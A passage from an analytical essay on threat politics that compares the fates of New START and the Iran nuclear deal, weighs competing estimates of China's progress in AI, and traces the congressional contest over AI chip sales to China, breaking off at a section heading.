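Russia stopped exchanging data and allowing inspections in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, but said it would still respect the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American report that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year. Trump, by then president again, called this a good idea but never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). When the treaty expired, Trump asked for a new and better one.

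There is little sign that outbidding caused this. Trump could not run again, and no prominent Republican was threatening to take a harder line. Russia had also stopped the inspections, which had been one of the treaty's main attractions. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, promised to discuss nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement set out no steps towards limits.

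### The case against the Iran deal

Critics of the Iran deal complained above all that its limits would expire. After ten years Iran could begin to install more and better centrifuges, and after 15 it could enrich as much uranium as it wanted. Obama said in April 2015 that by about the thirteenth year the time Iran needed to make material for a bomb could shrink almost to zero. Iran could therefore comply fully with the deal and still end up with an internationally accepted nuclear industry that was close to being able to produce a weapon.

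Supporters replied that Iran's promise not to build a nuclear weapon had no expiry date, and that some inspections would continue. A future president could still use sanctions or force, and would know far more about Iran's programme by then. Without a deal, Iran could start expanding the programme at once. This is a good reason to prefer the deal to no deal, but not to reject the view that more pressure would have produced a better one.

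The deal also left out Iran's missiles, and the United Nations restrictions on them were to end after eight years. It did not require Iran to stop arming groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. Critics expected Iran to spend some of the money from sanctions relief on missiles and on these groups. Supporters accepted that it might, but argued that a hostile Iran would be more dangerous with a nuclear weapon than without one. The United States could keep its separate sanctions over missiles and terrorism. Adding missiles and armed groups to the talks might have made any agreement impossible.

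Verification was another source of dispute. Davenport (2015), in *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal*, describes an argument over Parchin, a military base where Iran had allegedly tested explosives for a nuclear warhead. Iran was to help collect samples there, which critics described as letting it inspect itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out nuclear inspections, replied that it monitored the process continuously. At other suspected sites, Iran could delay inspectors for up to 24 days. Traces of uranium usually last longer than that, but evidence of other weapons work might not.

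Four Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer and Ben Cardin, found the critics' case convincing and opposed the deal, even though their own party's president had made it. Schumer's main concern was what Iran could do after ten years. They had to consider voters who cared about Israel's security, but they were not competing with Republicans to sound toughest.

### How a minority saved the deal

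In March 2015, during the nuclear talks, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators sent an open letter to Iran's leaders. They warned that the next president could revoke an agreement "with the stroke of a pen", as PBS reported. Three of the signatories, Marco Rubio, Ted Cruz and Rand Paul, were likely candidates for president. Iran's foreign minister replied that revoking the deal would violate international law, according to *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders* (Rome, 2015). The State Department later described the deal as a set of political commitments, which supports the senators' claim that a president could easily leave it.

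In the letter, the senators warned Iran that an American promise might last less than two years, a risk Putnam calls involuntary defection. Iran accepted the deal anyway, perhaps because it wanted the sanctions lifted soon or expected the other governments to keep the deal going.

Corker did not sign. He had drafted a bill to give Congress time to review an agreement and vote on it. According to the Council for a Livable World, when the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, tried to rush the bill to a vote, its Democratic co-sponsors rebelled and he backed down. Cotton and Rubio then proposed amendments that might have wrecked it. Rubio's would have required Iran to recognise Israel's right to exist. The Daily Signal's *Senate Votes to Give Congress Review Over Iran Nuclear Deal* reported that McConnell prevented debate on the amendments because he feared losing Democratic support. The Senate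 passed the bill by 98 votes to 1, with Cotton against.

A treaty would have needed the support of two thirds of the Senate, but the review law put the burden of winning a two-thirds vote on the deal's opponents. To stop the deal, they had to pass a resolution of disapproval and then override Obama's veto with two thirds of each house. Just over a third of either house could therefore save it. In the Senate, 34 supporters would be enough, the same number that could have defeated a treaty.

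In September the House voted 269 to 162 against a resolution approving the deal, with 25 Democrats joining the Republicans. In the Senate, opponents tried to end debate so that they could vote to disapprove the deal, but they got 58 of the 60 votes they needed. Two more attempts failed, so Obama never had to use his veto.

In a floor speech in the Congressional Record, one opponent of the Iran deal told colleagues that "the American people will remember" where they stood. Only 42 senators had voted to protect the deal, 25 short of the 67 that a treaty would have needed if every senator voted. The next president could repudiate it knowing that most of Congress already had.

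### From the Republican primaries to withdrawal

The Republican candidates for president agreed that the Iran deal was bad, so they competed over how quickly they would end it. In July 2015 Scott Walker, the governor of Wisconsin, promised to terminate it on his first day in office. Jeb Bush said that a new president should first appoint advisers and consult allies. Walker answered that a president should be ready to act immediately. Cruz promised to tear the deal to shreds on his first day.

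Trump was at first more cautious than Walker or Cruz. In August 2015 he called the Iran deal terrible but said he would enforce it strictly, because tearing up a contract was difficult. By March 2016 he told a pro-Israel audience that dismantling the deal was his "number one priority", though he promised in the same speech to enforce it. His move towards his rivals' position looks like outbidding, but he may instead have become more hostile to the deal as he learned more about it, or he may have been suiting his words to the audience.

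Trump stayed in the Iran deal for more than a year after taking office. The 2015 review law required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that sanctions relief was still justified. Separate laws required him to renew the sanctions waivers every few months, so Trump had to keep approving an agreement he had promised to end. He certified it twice in 2017 and refused in October. The Republican Congress could then have restored sanctions through a fast-track procedure but did not. In the spring of 2018 he replaced his secretary of state and national security adviser, who had both favoured staying, with two strong opponents of the deal. On 8 May he announced that the United States was withdrawing.

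The International Atomic Energy Agency had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, and its director said so again the day after Trump's announcement. Iran had twice slightly exceeded a limit on heavy water, a material used in some reactors, and had corrected the problem. A week before the withdrawal, Israel had revealed a stolen archive of Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. The archive supported the critics' view that Iran had lied about that work, but it did not show that Iran was breaking the deal.

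Trump's stated reasons were mostly the critics' earlier objections: the expiry dates, Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. He hoped that renewed sanctions would force Iran to accept a stricter agreement, but none followed. Critics had feared that Iran would expand its programme when the limits expired. Iran began to exceed them in 2019, years before they were due to expire, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to the level used in weapons.

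### Weighing the explanations

The most obvious difference between the two agreements is that New START was a treaty and the Iran deal was not. Obama therefore had to win over Republicans before New START could take effect, and some of them later had a stake in it. He could protect the Iran deal with Democratic votes alone, so he never built a coalition that would defend it under a Republican president. But Trump could have left the Iran deal even if it had been a treaty. In 2019, after the United States had accused Russia of violating a treaty on medium-range missiles, he withdrew from that treaty, which the Senate had approved by 93 votes to 5 in 1988.

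The Iran deal's legal form was partly a result of domestic opposition. When a congressman asked in July 2015 why the deal was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore." An agreement that lacks support is more likely to take a weaker legal form, so the lack of support may explain its later collapse better than the legal form does.

Concessions to opponents probably did more for New START. Obama could promise money for American weapons without asking Russia, much as Kennedy had promised safeguards to the Joint Chiefs in 1963. The bargain still held in 2018, when Corker said at a hearing that modernisation and warhead reductions "go hand in hand" and the Democrat Robert Menendez warned that his party's support for the spending depended on continued arms control. A Republican who wanted new missiles therefore had a reason to keep the treaty. Critics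 of the Iran deal mainly wanted longer-lasting limits and restrictions on missiles, which Iran would have had to accept. Obama could offer Israel more military aid, but that did not address their main complaint.

New START had clearer military support than the Iran deal. The Joint Chiefs unanimously called for its ratification, and seven former commanders of American nuclear forces agreed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Military Leaders and Bipartisan National Security Officials Overwhelmingly Support New START*. Retired officers signed letters both for and against the Iran deal. In October 2017, however, Trump's defence secretary, James Mattis, told senators that staying in the deal was in the national interest. Trump withdrew from it seven months later. Such endorsements may help persuade undecided senators, but they have less effect on a president who has already made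 up his mind.

Iran's reputation also made its deal harder to defend. Iran had held American diplomats hostage in 1979, and militias it supported had killed American soldiers in Iraq. In 2010, Russia seemed more like a difficult partner than an enemy. By 2018 it had annexed Crimea and interfered in an American election, yet New START remained in force. Reputation may therefore explain the votes in Congress better than it explains what happened to the agreements afterwards.

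NATO governments supported New START, but America's allies were divided over the Iran deal. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, addressed Congress in March 2015 to oppose the emerging deal, which gave American hawks a respected foreign ally to cite. Britain, France and Germany had helped to negotiate the deal and unsuccessfully urged Trump to keep it.

Leaving New START would also have done the United States more direct military harm. It would have ended American inspections in Russia and freed Russia to deploy more warheads against the United States. In 2019 the general in charge of American nuclear forces testified that the treaty gave valuable information about Russian forces and made their future size more predictable. Leaving the Iran deal let Trump restore sanctions immediately, while most of the risk lay in what Iran might do later. New START also continued unless a president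 acted to end it, whereas the Iran deal needed the president's signature every few months.

Nearly all these differences favoured New START, so two cases cannot show which mattered most. If Obama had submitted the Iran deal as a treaty, the Senate would almost certainly have rejected it, and nobody could have observed whether treaty status would have protected it from Trump. The political setting had also changed by 2015, when Republicans held 54 Senate seats and their presidential primary campaign was under way.

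The senators who took part in both debates allow a slightly better comparison. Six of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START were still in the Senate in 2015. Five of them, including Corker and Alexander, refused to sign Cotton's letter, but all six opposed the Iran deal in September. A general dislike of arms agreements is unlikely to explain their opposition, since they had defied their leaders to support New START. They may have objected to the terms, or they may have become more afraid of Republican primary voters. Richard Lugar, the treaty's leading Republican supporter, had lost his own primary in 2012 to a challenger who attacked him for working with Obama.

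## Competing estimates of China's progress in AI

American politicians and technology companies often describe AI as a race that China could win. They may mean that Chinese models are as good as American ones, that China has the computing power to overtake the United States, or that more of the world will use Chinese AI. They may also mean that China's armed forces will gain more from AI, or that the Chinese government is trying to build superintelligence first. By late 2026 the evidence supported some of these claims much better than others.

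Few officials say that China is already ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump as insisting that "we are leading China, and all others". The usual warning is that the US lead is small and could soon disappear, which is harder to disprove than a claim about the present.

### How the race claim spread

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing the race to 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official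 later concluded that his claim about China was a sales pitch.

Other companies used the race with China to argue for policies that sometimes contradicted each other. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, wanted the Pentagon to spend more on it. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign against a Californian safety-testing bill, saying the bill would help China take the lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the Chinese threat in calling for tighter export controls, while Nvidia said America wins by selling its technology to the world. In 2025 OpenAI sent the government policy proposals that mentioned China more than 30 times, even in its case for looser copyright rules.

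Official bodies repeated the warning. In 2021 a national commission on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, the kind of project Altman had attributed to China seven years earlier.

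On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model reportedly trained for less than $6 million. A week later Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value in one day, according to *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026). David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's order on AI, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies. But Trump had cancelled the order on the day R1 came out, so Sacks was using the model to justify the decision after the fact.

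In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The method, called distillation, trains one model on a stronger model's answers to a huge number of questions. An unnamed American official told Reuters that this was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese companies could stay close behind for years and still struggle to get ahead, because once they caught up they would have no stronger model to copy.

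Most of this was lobbying by companies seeking contracts or lighter regulation. Politicians tried to outbid each other on China mainly in election campaigns, and rarely over AI. In 2020, for example, Trump called Biden weak on China, and Biden said that China was manipulating Trump (Rosenberg 2025, *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*). But by 2026, the claim that the US was in an AI race with China was making cooperation on AI politically harder to support. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

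### Model quality

The most useful measurements estimate how long ago the best American models were as good as the best Chinese models are now. Most cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with the first publicly available closed model to match its score. On 3 December 2026, that was a Claude model from 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

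Other researchers have found longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, averaged the gap over most of 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch analyst Barry, considers only hacking and related skills. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested one DeepSeek model in April. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI), some with public questions and others with private ones.

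| Source | What it compared with the best closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | The best open-weight models since January 2026, on general ability | 4 months on average |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, on cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on a range of skills | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, on published questions | 4–6 months |
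| *How far behind are open models?* | Open models, on private questions | 8–10 months |

Timing explains part of the spread between the estimates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, and its lag grew by a day each day after that. People can therefore make the gap look small by quoting the figure from release day, or large by waiting until just before the next Chinese release. CAISI's result also covers only one model, and stronger Chinese models came out later in the year.

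The choice of test matters at least as much. Developers may train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so it may do better on those than on questions it has never seen. A Chinese model can also be close to the best in one skill and far behind in another. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 tied one of OpenAI's leading models in a general ranking of text answers. Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking.

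Some reports give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures for June 2026. In October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These small percentages depend on how a test awards points. In Raschka's data, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the best American model 368, so the same gap can be described as 8 per cent or as three months.

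All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that a company may have reached a given score in private long before it released anything. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Public scores therefore probably understate the American lead, although Chinese companies may also be holding models back.

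Forecasts of when China will catch up are less reliable than measurements of the present gap. In *Prediction*, Dborin examined a popular chart whose trend implied that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026. He instead found a steady lag of just under five months across 18 benchmarks. On the predicted day, Raschka found that the best open model was still three months behind.

### Computing capacity

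American hawks do not generally say that China has more computing power than the United States. David Feith, who worked on technology and national security in Trump's White House, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that computing power was America's decisive advantage. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) cites estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, and a forecast that Huawei would produce 1–2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's output higher, at about 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

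Individual data centres show a similar difference. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units visible in satellite photographs and used the amount of heat these could remove to estimate how much electricity the computers used. They then used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

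The true figure for Horinger could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the top of that range is only about 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites that might match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

Comparing the largest sites does not show each country's total computing power, and Chinese companies also use chips that Huawei did not make. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. That implies a total of roughly two million, less than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 in late 2026. In March, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super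 Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send restricted chips to China through Malaysia.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of an article in the South China Morning Post, foreign cloud services would give China about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about 12 times the capacity of Horinger. An estimate based only on data centres in China would miss this capacity.

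China's strongest asset is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast programme of power construction that could help China narrow the gap with the United States. Power cannot replace chips, however. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centres of all kinds at just over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. It also reports that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, so a speaker can cite a respectable source for either a high or a low figure.

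### Adoption

For David Sacks, winning the race means that "the world runs on the American technology stack", from chips to software. By this standard China could win without ever having the best model, because many customers would accept a slightly weaker model that cost less. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model in September 2026 scored three points below the best closed one on a widely used index and cost 60 per cent as much. Mozilla favours open models, but the price difference is easy to check.

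Chinese policy also puts more weight on adopting AI than on developing the most advanced models. The government's "AI+" plan mainly aims to spread AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 345 million monthly users.

The spread of Chinese AI abroad is harder to measure. CAISI found in an earlier study that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in adoption but were contributing to a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models worldwide. Anyone can run an open-weight model privately, so its developer may not know how many people use it. The developer may also earn little from them. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, although CAISI (2026) reports that this had doubled every year since 2022.

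### Military use

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, has said that either America will own AI or China and Russia will. No public test shows how well Chinese forces use AI, and a high score on a general benchmark is weak evidence that an army can use a model in battle.

Hacking is the closest thing to a military skill that researchers have measured. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that a British and American government study in July 2026 scored Kimi K3 at 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) cautions that Kimi's score comes from just 41 tasks on a single benchmark.

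Even if Chinese models are weaker, Chinese hackers may not be worse equipped, because they can use American ones. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's Claude Code tool to attack about 30 companies and government bodies. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and about four of the attacks succeeded. Feith also cites a Reuters report that two Chinese universities with close links to the armed forces had bought Super Micro servers. Both cases support the hawks' view that China will put American technology to military use, but they do not show that China is ahead in AI.

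### Intent to build superintelligence

The American commission's call for a Manhattan Project would make most sense if China were also trying to reach AGI as fast as possible, but Chinese government documents do not describe such an effort. According to Transformer, the AI+ plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for AGI is also closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI", so documents that use it may not be referring to a machine that outperforms people at almost everything.

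A government might leave a secret project out of its published plans, but large data centres are difficult to hide from satellites. A serious attempt to build AGI by current methods would probably need an enormous amount of computing power in one place, and Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to bring the country's chips together. This is better evidence than the wording of a plan, but it is not conclusive, because a government could rent chips or divide the work among several sites.

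Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But they have much less money than their American competitors. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that building larger language models is the way to reach AGI, and think an AI would first have to learn by acting in the physical world.

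China's caution may partly reflect a shortage of chips, so it could change if the shortage eased. Rendall and colleagues think China is not clearly racing now, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. An American Manhattan Project for AI, intended to beat China, could therefore push China into racing.

### The charge of inflation and the reply

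Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, makes the accusation most directly, writing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that some of these actors may be deliberately inflating the threat, though others probably believe what they say. They compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had inside information and a financial interest in confrontation, such as the Air Force during the missile gap debate.

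These criticisms are not fully independent. Transformer's article draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on the same paper. An interest in contracts also doesn't make a warning false, since Scale AI would have wanted a larger Pentagon budget whether or not China was catching up.

Feith replies that the threat is real because China could catch up if the United States let it. He points to smuggling, the copying of American models and gaps in export controls. His argument doesn't depend on an inflated estimate of China's present strength, and he stresses in his testimony how far behind Chinese chips are.

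Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that China's weakness is a reason to reject any agreement. They say China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would like to slow the leader down. They also expect China to cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to the rules. The hawks' argument in 1960 depended on the Soviet Union being ahead, or nearly so. If Dodge and Hochberg are right, a hawk can oppose an AI agreement while estimating Chinese strength accurately, and correcting inflated estimates would do little to change that hawk's mind.

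The article predicts that China will cheat, mainly because of its record in trade agreements, where cheating has different rewards and is easier to survive. It also argues that verification is almost impossible, because the same AI model can do harmless or dangerous work and outsiders cannot inspect computing time or electricity supply. The article discloses that this part was largely the work of Claude, an AI model. The verification argument is strong for limits on how people use a model but weaker for limits on computing power, since Cottier and Bye could estimate the number of chips at a Chinese site from photographs of its roof. But their highest estimate was about four times their lowest, so without inspectors a country could still hide a lot of computing power.

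### When low estimates mislead

Understating Chinese ability can also be useful, because selling advanced chips to China is easier to defend if the buyers seem unlikely to do anything dangerous with them. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has dismissed the belief that AGI will arrive soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong", Transformer reports. If he is right, a few years' advantage in chips matters much less. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

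Supporters of chip sales can also argue from a high estimate of China's progress. They say that if Huawei will soon match Nvidia, export controls cost American companies money and only speed up their competitor. The evidence on Huawei's output contradicts that forecast. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

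Feith takes Chinese complaints about chip shortages as proof that export controls work, and he may be right. But supporters of the controls may overestimate the American lead if they judge it by computing capacity alone. The best Chinese models are months behind, not years, although Horinger has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Efficient methods, copying and foreign chips have helped to make up the difference. In November 2026 the American government and AI companies acted against smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation together, and Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, suggested that the American lead was growing to nine months. Raschka's figures from the following week do not yet show this change.

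American intelligence agencies grew complacent in a similar way about Soviet missiles in the 1960s.

### Emphasis, inflation and a verdict

Rosenberg, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, distinguishes threat inflation, which she defines as knowingly exaggerating a threat to persuade, from threat emphasis, in which the speaker sincerely believes the threat is huge and uses fear to prompt action. Her test depends on what the speaker believes, so a sincere official who badly misreads the evidence is not inflating the threat. A test based on the evidence available at the time would count that official's claim as inflated, and it has the advantage that outsiders can apply it.

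Warnings about China can be useful. They helped Congress pass the CHIPS and Science Act, which supports American chip production. But Rosenberg argues that even an honest warning can later constrain the person who gives it. In 1947 President Harry Truman presented communism as a global danger to win funding for Greece and Turkey. Republicans then asked why he was not doing more against the communists in China. The following year he approved aid to the Chinese Nationalists, though he had warned that it would be "pouring money down a rat hole". A president who wins support for AI spending by warning about China could face similar attacks when proposing an agreement with it.

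Judged by the evidence of late 2026, the five claims come out as follows.

| Claim | Verdict | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models are as good as American ones | Inflated as a general claim, but "a few months behind" is accurate | New Chinese models that lead on private tests as well as public ones |
| China has the computing power to overtake the United States | Inflated, even allowing for smuggled and rented chips | Very large chip sales, or a breakthrough at Huawei |
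| More of the world will use Chinese AI | Plausible but unproven | Reliable figures on use outside China |
| China's armed forces will gain more from AI | Unproven, though Chinese military use is a real danger | Evidence of what Chinese forces can do with AI in practice |
| China's government is racing to build superintelligence | Inflated when stated as fact | Signs that Beijing is concentrating chips and money on one project |

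The last claim, that China has already decided to build superintelligence first, probably most reduces the chances of an agreement, because Americans who believe it will expect China to break any limit it accepts. Negotiators can work with a rival that is three or eight months behind, and its progress may even give them a reason to hurry.

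## The contest over AI chip sales to China

For years, Democrats and Republicans largely agreed that the United States should keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. In his second term, President Donald Trump began letting American companies sell some of them there in return for a share of the revenue. Democrats said he was helping China win the AI race, and the White House replied that it was Joe Biden who had been lax. This dispute is the clearest test of whether outbidding already happens in AI politics, because the bills and votes of the same politicians show who kept or changed their position as the policy shifted.

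### From refusal to revenue sharing

The Biden administration introduced its main export controls on AI chips in October 2022 and revised them in October 2023 and December 2024. It aimed to keep as large a lead over China as possible, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). It also wrote a rule that sorted other countries into three tiers of access. The Trump administration withdrew that rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

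Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to be just weak enough to sell in China under the Biden limits. The Trump administration blocked those sales in April 2025 but reversed the decision in July. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of the revenue from their Chinese sales, after Trump had asked for 20. In December the administration approved sales of the far more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began judging licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

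The January rule caps sales of each chip to China at half its US sales. Khawam (2026) points out in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that this would still let China buy the equivalent of nearly 900,000 H200s, about twice what its own factories are expected to produce in 2026. Exporters must certify that their customers have checks to keep the chips away from the Chinese military. Critics say nobody can enforce this once the chips are in China.

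| Date | What the administration did | What happened in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to December 2024 | Biden restricted advanced chips | Both parties broadly agreed |
| April 2025 | Trump blocked the H20 | Members introduced a chip-tracking bill in May |
| July to August 2025 | Allowed the H20 again, for 15 per cent of revenue | The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in its defence bill, but the final bill left it out |
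| December 2025 | Approved the H200, for 25 per cent | Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act |
| January 2026 | Began case-by-case licensing | A House committee approved AI OVERWATCH by 42 votes to 2, and the tracking bill by 42 to 0 in March |

### What the bills would do

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. The Senate supported it, but the White House and the House leadership did not, and negotiators dropped it in late 2025.

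The AI OVERWATCH Act would regulate exports of advanced chips like arms sales. Under the version that the House committee approved, the government would have to tell Congress at least 30 days before licensing H200 sales to China, and Congress could pass a resolution to stop them. For stronger chips, such as Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, the government would have to refuse every licence. The president could veto the resolution, which weakens the review of H200 sales. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to block arms sales under the law that the bill copies, and none succeeded. But each sale would become public, and members of Congress could make the president defend it.

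The Chip Security Act, which passed its committee 42 to 0, would require a way to check where exported chips are. Exporters would have to report any chips that were diverted or tampered with. Tom Cotton, a Republican, leads the Senate version. A third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict exports of chipmaking machines and press the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. Its sponsors include Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader.

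In July 2026 senators agreed to put AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The bill then stalled until after the November election, in which Democrats won both houses. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add the three measures to the bill. The negotiated terms would ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and keep the 30-day review for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). They are also meant to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely in other countries.

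None of the three bills had become law by early December. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that the restrictions on chipmaking machines might be delayed until the following year. Any bill that has not passed by January must be reintroduced in the new Congress. Members of both parties sponsor all three, so the change of control is unlikely to end support for them.

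### The September press conference

On 23 September 2026, during Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, Schumer and two other Democratic senators held a press conference to demand votes on the chip bills. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes Schumer as saying, "Trump is handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race." He urged Trump to "draw a hard line". A White House spokesperson replied that the same Democrats had "twiddled their thumbs" while Biden let critical technologies go abroad, and said that Trump had introduced the most rigorous export controls in modern history.

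Both sides overstated their case. Schumer was right that Trump had made export controls negotiable, which earlier presidents had refused to do, but China had bought few of the chips. H200 sales there brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Faisal reports that Nvidia later stopped those sales. The White House was right that Biden had also allowed some sales, but its claim to unmatched rigour is hard to reconcile with a rule that made licences easier to get.

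Each side accused the other of weakness and claimed to be tougher, which looks like outbidding, but their positions had changed much less than their rhetoric. Schumer was defending roughly the policy his party had supported under Biden, and the White House responded with a statement but did not tighten any rule. In the earlier example of Adams and Baker, each candidate adopted a harder policy in response to the other's. Here, Trump had moved towards allowing more sales, and his critics were trying to reverse that.

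The bills became stricter after 2025, but the changes followed Trump's chip approvals. The GAIN AI Act came during the dispute over the H20, and the stricter AI OVERWATCH Act came in the month he approved the H200. Republicans and Democrats also wrote the bills together. Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the Senate version of AI OVERWATCH with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, and FDD Action (2026) lists two more senators from each party as original cosponsors. Negotiators later softened the MATCH Act by replacing an outright ban on servicing certain machines in China with a requirement that companies get American permission. Sponsors who mainly wanted to look tougher than one another would have had little reason to share credit or weaken the terms.

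### Why Republican hawks held back

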